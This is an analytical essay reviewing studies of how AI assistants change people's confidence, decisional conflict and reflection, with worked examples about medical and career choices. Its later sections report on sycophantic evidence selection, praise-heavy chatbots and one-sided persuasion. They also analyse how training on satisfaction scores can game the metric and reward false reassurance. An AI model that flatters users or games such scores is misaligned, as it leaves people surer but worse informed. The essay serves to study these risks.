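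A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. People were more confident after long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, than after short ones of 24 to 34 words. They were least confident when they saw only the answer and a phrase about how sure the model was. The extra text did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They ranked the correct answer higher 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with no explanation.

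Steyvers and colleagues also found that people estimated more accurately whether the AI was right in cases where its wording matched the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" for a doubtful answer. But people did not answer more questions correctly themselves, because they rarely had a better answer and could not look one up during the experiment. They agreed with the AI 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the AI on the same questions.

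The researchers deliberately included many questions that were hard for the models, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Some of the overconfidence may reflect a reasonable expectation that the models would do better.

A much smaller study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4, a 2023 model, would answer follow-up questions. With the model's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. They first predicted without explanations, so practice may account for some of the increase.

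Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, report that any explanation can raise confidence, even one written for a different case. Two AI models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, judged how far off a forecast of electricity use was. Their average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without an explanation, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with a mismatched one, while their accuracy hardly changed. These results are not evidence about people. Lukassen and colleagues think the effect may be larger in people, but they did not test that.

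### When the AI is wrong

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) planted errors in the AI's answers, so their results depend less on the age of the model. In their first experiment, 359 people tried seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

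About a third of the participants worked alone. The others could consult GPT-4o, which had secret instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short justification. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the AI solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

Participants consulted the AI on about half the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". But the 79.8% includes cases where people would have made the same mistake anyway, since the AI's wrong answers were the tempting ones and people working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

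Participants with access to the AI rated their overall confidence at 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 for those without it. The AI was wrong about half the time, so participants with access averaged about 51% accuracy. Access raised accuracy by about 5 points and confidence by nearly 12. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the AI were not clearly less confident.

In the third experiment, 450 people rated their confidence after each puzzle. Their confidence averaged 82.2 when the AI was available and 77.5 when it was not. The ratings were somewhat informative, since the odds of a correct answer rose by 22% with each additional 10 points of confidence. But people were about as confident when the AI was wrong as when it was right, although they solved only 37.7% of the puzzles when it was wrong and 74.4% when it was right.

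Some of these participants earned a bonus for each correct answer and found out immediately whether they were right. They rejected the AI's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. They were also more accurate on puzzles where the AI was wrong (45.5% against 30.7%), but still much less accurate than they were without AI (64.2%). They received the bonus and the feedback together, so the experiment can't show which helped.

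Like Nahar and colleagues, Shaw and Nave measured need for closure in people using AI, with the 15-item scale in their first experiment. People with a stronger need for closure were no more likely to consult the AI, but when they did, they were more likely to adopt its answer (odds ratio 2.11, 95% confidence interval 1.05 to 4.25). This fits Kruglanski's idea that such people seize on the first adequate answer, but the interval almost includes 1, and this was one of several traits tested.

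### Higher scores, similar overestimates

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) used 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test and a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. In the second of their two experiments, some people had to consult the AI on every problem and others worked alone. The researchers promised both groups a bonus for estimating their own scores accurately.

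| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 245 | 207 |
| Average score out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Average estimate of own score | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |

People with AI solved 3.6 more problems than people working alone, and their estimates of their own scores were 3.5 higher. Both groups overestimated by about the same amount, so on this measure AI didn't make overconfidence worse. But people with AI had less room to overestimate, because they scored higher and nobody could guess above 20. Their average overestimate was 57% of the largest possible one, compared with 38% for people working alone.

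In the first experiment, the researchers gave all 246 participants the AI and compared them with people from an earlier study who had worked without it. Their statistical model indicated that the AI users tended more strongly to overestimate, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. People who said they had more technical knowledge of AI overestimated slightly more. When asked how they had used the AI, 59% gave answers suggesting they relied on it heavily, often by pasting in the question and accepting the reply.

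Whether people using AI are overconfident depends partly on how good the AI is. GPT-4o solved about 13.7 of the 20 problems on its own. If a newer model solved 19, people who accepted its answers and guessed they had scored 17 would be underestimating their score.

### Results that point the other way

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) found that adding explanations to an AI's predictions had no substantial effect on calibration, the agreement between how confident people are and how often they are right. In the study, 320 people judged from a table of facts whether someone earned above a certain income, or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw a prediction that GPT-4o had made in March 2025, and some also saw a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Accuracy did not clearly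 differ between the groups.

This seems to conflict with what Steyvers and colleagues found, but the experiments differed in important ways. Marusich's participants could see the facts behind each prediction and learned after every decision whether they had been right. Her team also tested whether people were right more often when they were more confident. If an explanation had made everyone equally surer of every decision, that test would not have detected it.

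People followed the AI's prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone. In an exploratory analysis, explanations seemed to increase reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, which would explain why accuracy did not improve.

In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 participants predicted their scores on a six-question final test. On average, the predictions were too low by 0.93 points in the group without AI and by 0.53 points in the group with ordinary AI help. The differences between groups could easily be due to chance, as could the differences in how well participants' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

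AI explanations can also make people less confident than other kinds of help do. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) compared ways of helping people check claims. People who read AI explanations were less confident than people who read retrieved passages, whether they were right or wrong, but both groups were too confident in their wrong judgments.

People may also notice when AI has taught them less. Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search on depth of learning*, report seven experiments with more than 10,000 participants. People who learned about a topic from AI summaries later wrote sparser and less original advice about it than people who had used web search. They also said their knowledge was shallower.

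### How true evidence can mislead a perfect reasoner

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that even someone who reasons perfectly can become too sure if the AI chooses evidence to fit what they already believe. This can happen when all the evidence is true. This selection is a form of sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user, which users often like.

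Suppose Paul wants to know how often men are satisfied after prostate surgery. He considers two hypotheses equally likely: that 80% of men are satisfied (H) and that 50% are (R). But he tells an assistant that he believes H and asks for some patients' stories. Suppose also that R is true.

A story from a satisfied patient is 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6 times as likely under H as under R, so it multiplies Paul's odds in favor of H by 1.6. A story from a dissatisfied patient multiplies them by 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so the average effect of a story is its expected log-likelihood ratio:

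average effect = P(satisfied) × ln(1.6) + P(dissatisfied) × ln(0.4)

The two probabilities depend on how the assistant picks the stories. If it picks them in the proportions that H predicts, the average effect is 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92, or about +0.19. If it picks them in the true proportions, the average effect is 0.5 × 0.47 − 0.5 × 0.92, or about −0.22. This is the typical result after ten stories:

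| How the assistant picks stories | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | Paul's belief in H |
|---|---|---|---|
| As H predicts | 8 | 2 | 87% |
| As they really occur | 5 | 5 | 10% |

If evidence arrives as often as H predicts, the average effect can't be negative, whatever the rival hypothesis R. This is because the opposite ratio, P(evidence | R) ÷ P(evidence | H), then averages at most 1. The average of a logarithm is never higher than the logarithm of the average, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so the logarithm of this ratio averages at most 0. The evidence therefore favors H on average unless the two hypotheses make identical predictions, though a single story can still count against H.

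Paul does the arithmetic correctly, but he wrongly assumes that the stories are a fair sample. If he knew how the assistant had picked them, he would realize that he could learn nothing about surgery from them, and he would still think H and R equally likely.

Batista and Griffiths also prove that the average belief across many such users does not change. Suppose that half the people with Paul's beliefs tell the assistant H and the other half tell it R. The first story will be from a satisfied patient 65% of the time, which raises the user's belief in H to 61.5%. The other 35% of the time, it lowers that belief to 28.6%, so the average is still 50%. As users hear more stories, most become surer of whichever hypothesis they named, and those who named R will be right only because they happened to start with it.

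### Finding the rule

Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people and GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants gave their best guess and rated how likely it was to be correct, from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot showed them another sequence.

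The researchers gave different groups different chatbots. If someone guessed that the numbers go up by 2, a confirming chatbot might show 8-10-12, while a disconfirming one might show 2-8-14. Another showed random even numbers whatever the person had guessed. The default chatbot ran the game without instructions on choosing sequences.

| Chatbot | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
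| Random sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Disconfirming | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Confirming | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Of the people who used a fifth chatbot, which was told to praise their thinking, 11.8% found the rule. People with the default chatbot found the rule a fifth as often as people who saw random sequences, yet they ended up slightly surer than they began. People who saw random sequences became much less confident, which was appropriate for the roughly 70% who still had the wrong rule. Ranking these four chatbots by how much surer people became would put the two least helpful ones on top.

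The evidence about accuracy comes mainly from the random sequences, because the difference between the confirming and disconfirming chatbots could be due to chance. People who saw random sequences were also the most likely to leave before giving a final confidence rating (16.1%, compared with 1.8% for the confirming chatbot), so the average change in confidence might have been different if they had stayed. The task was also a five-minute game with nothing at stake. People asking about a cancer treatment may question an assistant more closely, or less closely if they badly want reassurance.

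### When confidence and accuracy rise together

AI help raised both confidence and accuracy in the law school experiment because GPT-4o was better at the problems than most people. Shaw and Nave's first experiment lets us estimate how much depends on the AI's accuracy. The first two rows of this table are based on their results, and the other two assume that people would be just as confident however often the AI was right.

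| | Accuracy | Confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 46% | 65 | 19 |
| AI right about half the time | 51% | 77 | 26 |
| AI always right | 71% | 77 | 6 |
| AI always wrong | 32% | 77 | 45 |

On these figures, an AI that was right more than about 36% of the time would improve people's accuracy on the puzzles. An AI that was always right would also leave them much less overconfident than people working alone. But their confidence would not fall if the AI got worse, so it would not help them notice the change. The assumption of constant confidence is plausible for seven puzzles without feedback, but people who used an unreliable assistant for months would probably start to doubt it.

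In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, feedback and payment raised people's accuracy with the AI available from 49.6% to 63.3%. Confidence did not reliably rise, so it ended up closer to accuracy.

Paul would get little feedback of this kind on his choice of treatment. An assistant can still make him surer and better informed about established facts, such as how often surgery causes impotence. But the experiments can't show whether it would help him choose the treatment that suits him. If he starts by saying he wants the cancer out, an assistant that selects evidence to match will make him surer of surgery, even if he would mind the side effects more than leaving the cancer in.

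## What happened when AI assistants were tested with these scales?

The results are mixed. In the largest of three clinical trials, a chatbot made no difference to patients' decisional conflict. In the other two, patients who used a chatbot reported less conflict on at least part of the scale, but there is no good evidence that they knew more. In a trial on career planning, people who talked to an AI system were slightly less sure of their plans afterward than people who answered the same questions on a form, though it is unclear whether that is bad.

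### Three clinical trials

In *Chatbot Use by Patients Seeking Urogynecologic Consultation*, Wood, O'Sullivan and Tunitsky-Bitton (2026) randomly assigned 125 patients with prolapse, incontinence or other urinary symptoms to three groups. One group asked ChatGPT-4o about their main concern before their first visit to a specialist, one did so after the visit, and one did not use it. Decisional conflict was low and did not differ between the groups, either immediately (P = 0.691) or three months later (P = 0.875). Patients' understanding of their diagnosis and their satisfaction with the visit were also similar.

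This is evidence against a large effect, but the trial could easily have missed a modest one. Each group had about 42 patients. If their scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 9 points, which is more than the average benefit of a decision aid in Cochrane's 2017 analysis. Scores were also low, perhaps because the patients had just talked to a specialist, so there was little room for improvement. The chatbot's answers may not have helped much, since they were written at an eleventh- to twelfth-grade reading level.

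In *Conversations in Health-Literacy using AI-Technology in OsteoArthritis (CHAT-OA)*, Lum, Dallas-Orr and colleagues report preliminary results for 51 patients with hip or knee arthritis. Before seeing a surgeon, one group used a generative AI chatbot that explained their diagnosis and took their goals into account (the researchers don't say which model). The other group had only the usual appointment. A month later, the chatbot users scored lower on three DCS items (about benefits, choice and decision making) and on the values clarity subscale (8.3 against 22.6).

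All four p-values were between 0.029 and 0.044, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The DCS has 16 items, five subscales and a total score, which allows 22 comparisons. If the researchers made all of them and the chatbot had no effect, about one would be significant by chance. Four is more than that, but people who give a low answer to one item tend to give low answers to others, so chance findings come in clusters. A simple correction for 22 tests would require a p-value below about 0.002. Lum and colleagues do not report a total score.

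The gap in values clarity is also smaller than it looks. Answering "strongly agree" instead of "agree" to one of the three items lowers the subscale score by 8.3 points, so one or two such changes would account for the whole gap. The listed measures include health literacy and anxiety, but no test of what patients knew about their treatment options. Reviewers rated the chatbot's answers as harmless, but a harmless answer can still favor one option. Because 81% of the patients had a joint replaced, many had probably committed to surgery by the time they completed the scale.

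The third trial was the smallest and found the largest difference in decisional conflict. In *Development and feasibility testing of a conversational chatbot supporting genetic education*, Tundealao, Heidt and colleagues (2026) studied cancer survivors who qualified for a test for inherited cancer risk. Their chatbot, Alex, used GPT-4 with a restricted set of sources that clinicians had checked. It explained the test, asked users whether they wanted it, and arranged test kits for those who did. The comparison group received a letter recommending an appointment with a genetic counselor.

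| | Chatbot | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 15 | 13 |
| Had the genetic test | 11 | 1 |
| DCS score at six months | 33.4 | 53.3 |
| Regret at six months (0 to 100) | 17.5 | 37.1 |
| Knowledge afterward (out of 10) | 4.0 | 3.9 |

These averages are very imprecise because they come from only 28 patients. Based on the spread of the scores, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in conflict is roughly 2 to 37 points, so the chatbot's true effect could be trivial or very large. After randomizing 37 patients, the researchers excluded 9 as ineligible, mostly for having already had a genetic test.

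Even if the difference is real, it probably isn't due to learning. Tundealao and colleagues suggest that patients in both groups may have looked up the answers to the knowledge questions, which could explain why the groups scored about the same. But looking up answers would not explain why people who had been through an education program still got only 4 out of 10.

The researchers offer several other explanations for the lower conflict. All 11 chatbot users who took the test got negative or inconclusive results, which were generally reassuring. Most of the comparison group had learned that they might carry an inherited risk and had done nothing further, and some may still have been deciding. So the trial largely compared people who had made a choice and seen the result with people who had not.

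The chatbot's wording may also have mattered. Early testers wanted clearer, more direct language, so the developers changed Alex's question about whether users wanted testing to a statement that testing was "highly recommended." Some testers had found Alex too forceful, so the developers also added an option to take more time. National guidelines favor testing for these patients, so the recommendation was sound. But a firm recommendation can make people more certain without teaching them anything, as happened with Paul's adviser.

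Researchers have also built AI assistants for more clearly preference-sensitive decisions. *PreCare* (2025) describes one for advance care planning, in which people decide what treatment they would want near the end of life. Its developers worked with 38 users and report that it encouraged people to think about their values and the consequences of their choices, and increased their knowledge. They list decisional confidence among their aims, so they too treat feeling surer as an improvement.

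### A chatbot against a form

In the most informative trial, Serena Soh and colleagues had young adults complete four career exercises over four days, either in conversation with GPT-4o or by answering nearly identical questions on a form. Participants chose a career goal, picked an obstacle and a strategy for overcoming it, planned three steps, and imagined their future selves. The trial did not use the DCS; participants answered questionnaires about career identity before the program, just after it and a month later. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) describes the trial and analyzes its conversations.

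Soh's team ran the trial first with 165 students and then with a national sample of 277, of whom 224 finished. The differences between the chatbot and the form were statistically significant only in the larger study. In this table, a positive number means that chatbot users scored higher.

| Outcome | Standardized coefficient |
|---|---|
| Exploration in depth | −0.08 |
| Identification with commitment | −0.07 |
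| Making career commitments | −0.07 |
| Making commitments in general | −0.05 |
| Career doubt | +0.04 |
| Career flexibility | +0.06 |
| Sense of purpose and meaning | −0.08 |
| Exploring a wider range of careers, one month later | +0.13 |

These effects are tiny. Psychologists usually call a coefficient of 0.1 small, and only the last one reaches that. Doubt, which has attracted the most attention, shows the smallest difference, and the researchers had not registered it as an outcome in advance. Still, the comparison is unusually fair. Both groups covered the same topics in the same order and wrote about 1,400 words each, so length can't explain the difference.

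Most studies of AI reflection tools have no such comparison group, and they typically report that users felt engaged and thought more deeply. Daily surveys in Soh's study showed improvement in both groups, so if the team had studied only the chatbot users, the program would have appeared to work.

A similar trial did not find the same loss of commitment. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) compared an AI career coach with a written questionnaire and with no support, among 517 people. Commitment to their goals did not differ between the three groups. People were initially more satisfied with the coach than with the questionnaire (by 0.52 standard deviations), but not at the follow-up. Those who used the coach made more progress than those with no support, but not clearly more than those who used the questionnaire.

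### What the chatbot did in 17,930 turns

Nepal and colleagues examined all 17,930 turns of conversation from 185 participants to find out why talking to the chatbot left people less settled. Two people coded a sample of 200 turns by hand, and language models that closely matched their judgments labeled the rest. The figures below are from the larger study.

The chatbot had instructions not to be "overly agreeable" and to ask "gently challenging" questions. It still praised or reassured people in 52% of its turns, or about a third if brief openers like "Great" are excluded. It challenged people in 1.2% of its turns and never challenged 55% of participants. It gave praise about half the time, whether people were exploring options, describing a problem or typing a few words.

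Praise did not seem to do any harm. It varied from 24% of turns for some participants to 73% for others, but those who received more of it did no worse on any outcome. More praise was associated with more doubt, but this link disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' initial doubt, since those who started out more doubtful had received more praise. Everyone received some praise, so the study can't show what would have happened without it. The study also did not measure whether the chatbot agreed with bad plans, since nobody could say which plans were bad.

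Pressure to decide, however, was associated with doubt. The chatbot asked each participant about ten times on average to settle on a goal, obstacle, strategy or step, and in 45% of these requests it also praised something they had said. About 15% of the answers were not decisions. In one exchange, the chatbot asked whether seeking advice or applying widely would work better, and the participant wanted to do both. The chatbot then asked which felt right as a next step, and the participant guessed it would be seeking advice, maybe next week. When the chatbot repeated a request in this way, just over half of participants committed to something, but they sounded less certain than usual (3.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.3).

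People who received more requests to decide reported more doubt at the end, with a standardized coefficient of 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.36). The association held after adjusting for their initial doubt and for how much they wrote. But this was the only one of 32 such tests to remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and it included only 107 people. The association weakened to 0.13 when the researchers left out the planning exercise, was not significant in the smaller study, and was gone a month later.

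The link between requests and doubt is also observational. The chatbot repeated its question when people hesitated, so an undecided person would receive more requests and report more doubt even if the requests had no effect. Adjusting for doubt at the start doesn't fully solve this, because someone can become undecided during the program.

The link may even be too strong to be entirely causal. Suppose the form asked for about five decisions and the number of requests from the chatbot had a standard deviation of five. The average chatbot user would then have faced one standard deviation more requests than a form user. If requests caused doubt at the rate the link implies, chatbot users should have been about 0.25 standard deviations more doubtful, but the actual difference was less than 0.1. Something else about the chatbot could have reduced doubt, but it seems more likely that indecision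 explains much of the link.

Nepal and colleagues recommend that a chatbot ask for each decision once and accept "I'm not sure" as an answer. This is sensible even if pressure turns out not to cause doubt, because a person who finds the options evenly balanced may have no better answer to give.

### Harm, or a more open mind?

The program was meant to help people explore careers and commit to one. In Soh's results, chatbot users committed less, felt less purpose in life, and saw less day-to-day improvement in mood, which looks like a modest failure. But they were also more flexible about their careers, and a month later they were exploring more widely. For people in their mid-twenties, that could be healthier than settling on the first plan that came to mind.

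The evidence leans slightly toward harm. People reported less exploration in depth, when they should have reported more if the chatbot had made them think harder. The chatbot also hardly ever raised an objection, so it gave them few new reasons for doubt. Nepal and colleagues had predicted that people who received more requests to decide would list more career options as still open, but they did not. However, the effect on later exploration was larger than any of the apparent harms, and it is the hardest to explain as mere discomfort.

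Researchers could learn more by checking who became doubtful. Before the program, participants could rate several careers on what matters to them. If doubt reflects better deliberation, it should rise mainly among people who rated their options about equally or whose first choice didn't match their ratings well. If doubt is a side effect of pressure, it should also rise among people with a clear, well-founded favorite. A follow-up a year later could show whether the doubtful participants had moved to careers that suited them better or had put off choosing.

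Randomizing the requests would also help, with one version of the chatbot repeating its question and another accepting the first answer. This would show whether pressure causes doubt, but not whether the doubt is bad for people.

The results also depend on when certainty is measured. People usually sounded surer at the end of a session (4.32 out of 5) than at the beginning (4.11), but chatbot users finished the program slightly less settled than people who had filled in a form. A developer who measured certainty only during conversations would have missed this and concluded that the chatbot was helping people settle.

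### Measuring the reflection itself

Researchers can also examine what people think about before they decide. *Reflection Before Action* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for this called PROBE. Coders sort a person's written thoughts into seven categories: beliefs, difficulties, experiences, feelings, intentions, insights from the past, and other people's perspectives. Breadth is the number of categories the person covers, and depth is the share of thoughts they support with reasons or details. Coders agreed fairly well with each other (kappa of 0.69 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement).

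Forty people used it to reflect on a decision such as whether to have children or buy a house, with a chatbot that only introduced the topic and encouraged detail. They touched on an average of 3.2 of the 7 categories, and about 80% of them elaborated on fewer than half of their thoughts. Yet they rated the breadth and depth of their thinking at about 3.9 out of 5. The researchers conclude that people overestimated how well they had reflected. This is plausible, but a rating out of 5 can't be compared directly with a count out of 7, and someone who covers three categories may have covered everything that matters to them.

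PROBE would probably distinguish Martin's week of thought from Paul's five minutes, which a certainty scale could not. But it doesn't check whether a person's beliefs are true. Paul could write at length about his fear of cancer, his family's views and his uncle's operation, and score well on both measures without learning about impotence.

The same team then built a chatbot, described in Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reflecti-Mate*, that tries to broaden and deepen people's thinking as they talk. It sorts their thoughts into internal ones, such as feelings and values, external ones, such as facts and constraints, and ones based on experience. For each category it calculates:

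attention = number of thoughts + number of elaborations

average depth = attention ÷ number of thoughts

Suppose Martin mentions three facts about surgery, four details supporting them, one feeling and no experiences. His attention scores are 7 for facts, 1 for feelings and 0 for experiences. The chatbot might broaden his thinking by asking about past experiences, or deepen it by asking him to say more about the feeling, which has a depth of only 1.

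In a trial with 128 people facing major life decisions, researchers compared this chatbot with one that used the same model, Phi-4, and had similar goals but did not keep track of people's thoughts. 72% of users of the tracking version agreed that its questions helped them integrate "head, heart, and gut", compared with 44% for the other version. The proportion who felt it helped them elaborate did not clearly differ (72% with tracking and 79% without). Users of the tracking version also expressed more emotion and intuition relative to analytical reasoning, according to a program that counts types of words.

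The tracking chatbot's script partly explains that last result. It included questions such as what emotions came up when people thought about the decision, and people who are asked about emotions will use emotional words. Before the session, the researchers asked people how clear they felt about their decision, and many already felt clear, with a median of 4 out of 5. They didn't ask again afterward, so the trial can't show whether either chatbot made people surer, or whether broader reflection raises or lowers certainty. Few of these studies address that second question.

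### A task with a right answer

An experiment on group decisions shows that AI can improve a decision without changing how people feel about the process. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three tried to choose the best of three job candidates in an online chat. Each member had some information that the others lacked and that pointed to a different candidate, so the group could identify the best one only by pooling what they knew.

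In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the discussion and could summarize it, encourage quiet members to speak, or argue for another candidate if the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. It did not know the candidates' qualifications or which one was best. All three members chose the best candidate in 15 of 46 groups without AI (33%) and 52 of 92 groups with it (57%).

The AI may have produced part of this gain by helping members agree, since groups with AI were also more likely to vote unanimously, whichever candidate they chose. But members of groups that shared one AI facilitator revealed more of their private information about the best candidate (2.3 facts on average, compared with 1.7).

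Members of groups with and without AI gave similar ratings for how well they had pooled information and weighed the options. If Córdova and colleagues had relied on those ratings, they would have concluded that the AI made no difference.

Most participants also saw at least one message from the system arguing for an alternative, which the career chatbot had failed to provide. The difference may be partly because GPT-5 is a newer model than GPT-4o, but the design probably helped too. Each time someone posted a message, one call to the model scored how useful a summary, a nudge or a counterargument would be, and a second call wrote the message if the score was high enough. Nepal and colleagues suggest a similar design for reflection tools, with a separate model used only to raise one counterpoint per session.

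It is less clear that such a system would help Martin. The best candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings, whereas Martin has to decide how much each consequence matters to him. An AI facilitator could still make sure that he and his wife had discussed the side effects of surgery and the strain of waiting for test results, but they would have no answer key to check whether they had chosen well.

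## What would happen if an assistant were trained to raise these scores?

An assistant trained to improve (that is, lower) people's DCS scores would probably make them feel better about their decisions. Whether the decisions also got better would depend on how the assistant lowered the scores. Nobody appears to have published a system trained on this scale or on any other self-report of how clear people feel about a choice. But researchers have trained AI systems on related signals, such as user satisfaction, and in the closest cases the signal improved while the replies got worse in other ways.

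In this kind of training, a model produces many replies, developers measure or predict how people would score them, and they adjust the model to produce more replies like the highest-scoring ones. If leaving out a risk improves the score, the training will make such omissions more common, even if nobody instructs the model to mislead people.

### Two ways to improve each subscale

To score well on the informed subscale, people have to agree that they know the options, their benefits and their risks. An assistant can raise the score by explaining all three. It can also raise it by mentioning fewer options, because a man who has never heard of radiotherapy won't notice that he knows nothing about its side effects. As Gehlbach and colleagues argued, people tend to assume that the information they have is enough.

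A long list of facts could improve this score too, even if every fact favored the same option. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had AI models argue for political positions in conversations with British adults. Models told to rely on facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as they could. So a one-sided case may both persuade people and leave them feeling well informed.

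Values clarity improves if the assistant asks what matters to the user and points out where those values conflict. It may also improve if the assistant tells users what should matter. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used an automated system to analyze 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. In a small minority of them, Claude gave firm moral verdicts, for example on whether a partner was "toxic", without helping users work out their own values. Users had usually asked for these verdicts and rarely objected to them.

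For the support subscale, an assistant could give useful help, such as preparing questions for a doctor or planning a difficult conversation with a relative, but sympathy is easier to give. A frightened patient may need sympathy, but training for it can have side effects. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that warmer models became more sycophantic, even though the instructions for writing warm replies required every factual detail to stay the same. The item about pressure offers little protection, because a firm recommendation can feel like support, as it did to Paul.

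An assistant can reduce uncertainty by comparing the options with the user's values. If one option clearly suits the user better, they will have good reason to feel surer. If the options are close, an honest comparison may leave them torn, whereas a confident recommendation could make them feel sure. Batista and Griffiths showed that selecting true evidence that fits what users already believe can have the same effect.

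The effective decision subscale may be the easiest to improve without helping anyone, because the assistant can wait until the user has chosen and then praise the choice. A more useful assistant would check that the choice fits the user's values and help them plan for the known risks. On one item, people rate whether their decision shows what is important to them, and they can later change their minds about the answer. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which users had sent personal messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many quickly regretted it, including one who commented, "it wasn't me."

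### Two assistants and a close choice

Suppose Martin's two options are about equally good for him. If he uses assistant A, which shows him that the choice is close, he answers "agree" to 13 items and "neither agree nor disagree" to the three uncertainty items. If he uses assistant B, which firmly recommends surgery, he gives the same 13 answers but strongly agrees with the uncertainty items.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
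|---|---|---|
| 13 other items | 13 × 1 = 13 | 13 × 1 = 13 |
| Three uncertainty items | 3 × 2 = 6 | 3 × 0 = 0 |
| Total DCS score | 19 ÷ 16 × 25 = 29.7 | 13 ÷ 16 × 25 = 20.3 |

A developer who selects on the score will choose B. A leaves Martin with clinically significant conflict by the stricter of the usual thresholds. Kaltoft and colleagues described this false clarity bias, but a developer of AI systems can act on it much more often than someone writing a leaflet.

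Companies can also act on much smaller differences than researchers usually look for. O'Connor usually plans studies to detect a difference of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, which is 4.5 to 6 points if the standard deviation is 15. A company that tested two versions of an assistant on 10,000 users each could reliably detect a difference of 0.6 points. It could therefore keep dozens of small wording changes that each made people slightly surer, without anyone noticing that together they amounted to a firm recommendation.

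### How much of a better score is real?

Let the improvement in the score be U + E. U is real improvement in the decision, expressed in points on the same scale, and E is everything else, such as reassurance, omission and chance. Both vary from one version of the assistant to another. If the relationship between real improvement and the total is linear, each point gained by selecting on the score brings this much real improvement on average:

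real improvement per point = Cov(U, U + E) ÷ Var(U + E) = (Var U + Cov(U, E)) ÷ Var(U + E)

Var is the variance, which measures how much something differs between versions. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if versions with more real improvement tend to have more of everything else, and negative if they tend to have less.

Suppose Var U is 4 and Var E is 12. If U and E are unrelated, the result is 4 ÷ (4 + 12), so only a quarter of each point is real. The table shows the average outcome when a developer tests 12 versions and keeps the one with the best score, assuming U and E are normally distributed.

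| Cov(U, E) | Real improvement per point | Gain in score | Real improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | 0.33 | 8.0 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 6.5 | 1.6 |
| −4 | 0 | 4.6 | 0 |
| −6 | −0.50 | 3.3 | −1.6 |

The developer sees a better score in every row, but in the last row the decisions get worse. This happens whenever Cov(U, E) is below −Var U, meaning that each point of real improvement tends to come with a loss of more than one point on everything else. Assistants A and B fit this description. If A's honest comparison is worth 3 points more than B's recommendation, B must be 12.4 points ahead on everything else to win by 9.4.

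Nobody knows these quantities for the DCS, because U has no direct measure. The correlations between knowledge and conflict in earlier studies don't provide them either, because those studies compared patients and the formula is about differences between assistants.

### When do help and reassurance conflict?

Better decisions and better scores are most likely to go together when people start out knowing little, one option is clearly better for them, and they can check what the assistant tells them. A clear explanation then improves both. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report something similar in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. At Meta, they trained a chatbot partly to attract "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. Replies predicted to get more hearts were generally also more helpful.

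Even so, training the chatbot harder to earn hearts made it less helpful. When Han's team gave hearts a small weight, users left 9.7% more hearts and helpfulness scores fell slightly. With three times the weight, hearts rose by 28% and helpfulness fell further. Safety scores fell in both versions. If the training went too far, the model could start ending its replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" The formula depends on the relationship between U and E staying the same, but training can produce replies unlike any in the original sample.

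Help and reassurance may be nearly unrelated when the reassurance is praise or a friendly tone that could accompany any advice. Selecting replies for higher scores then wastes much of its effect but does little harm. Sharma and colleagues found a comparable result using 360 prompts they wrote to invite an AI to take over the user's judgment. They picked the best of up to 32 replies with a standard preference model, which predicts which replies people would favor. This did not substantially change the share of replies that took over the user's judgment.

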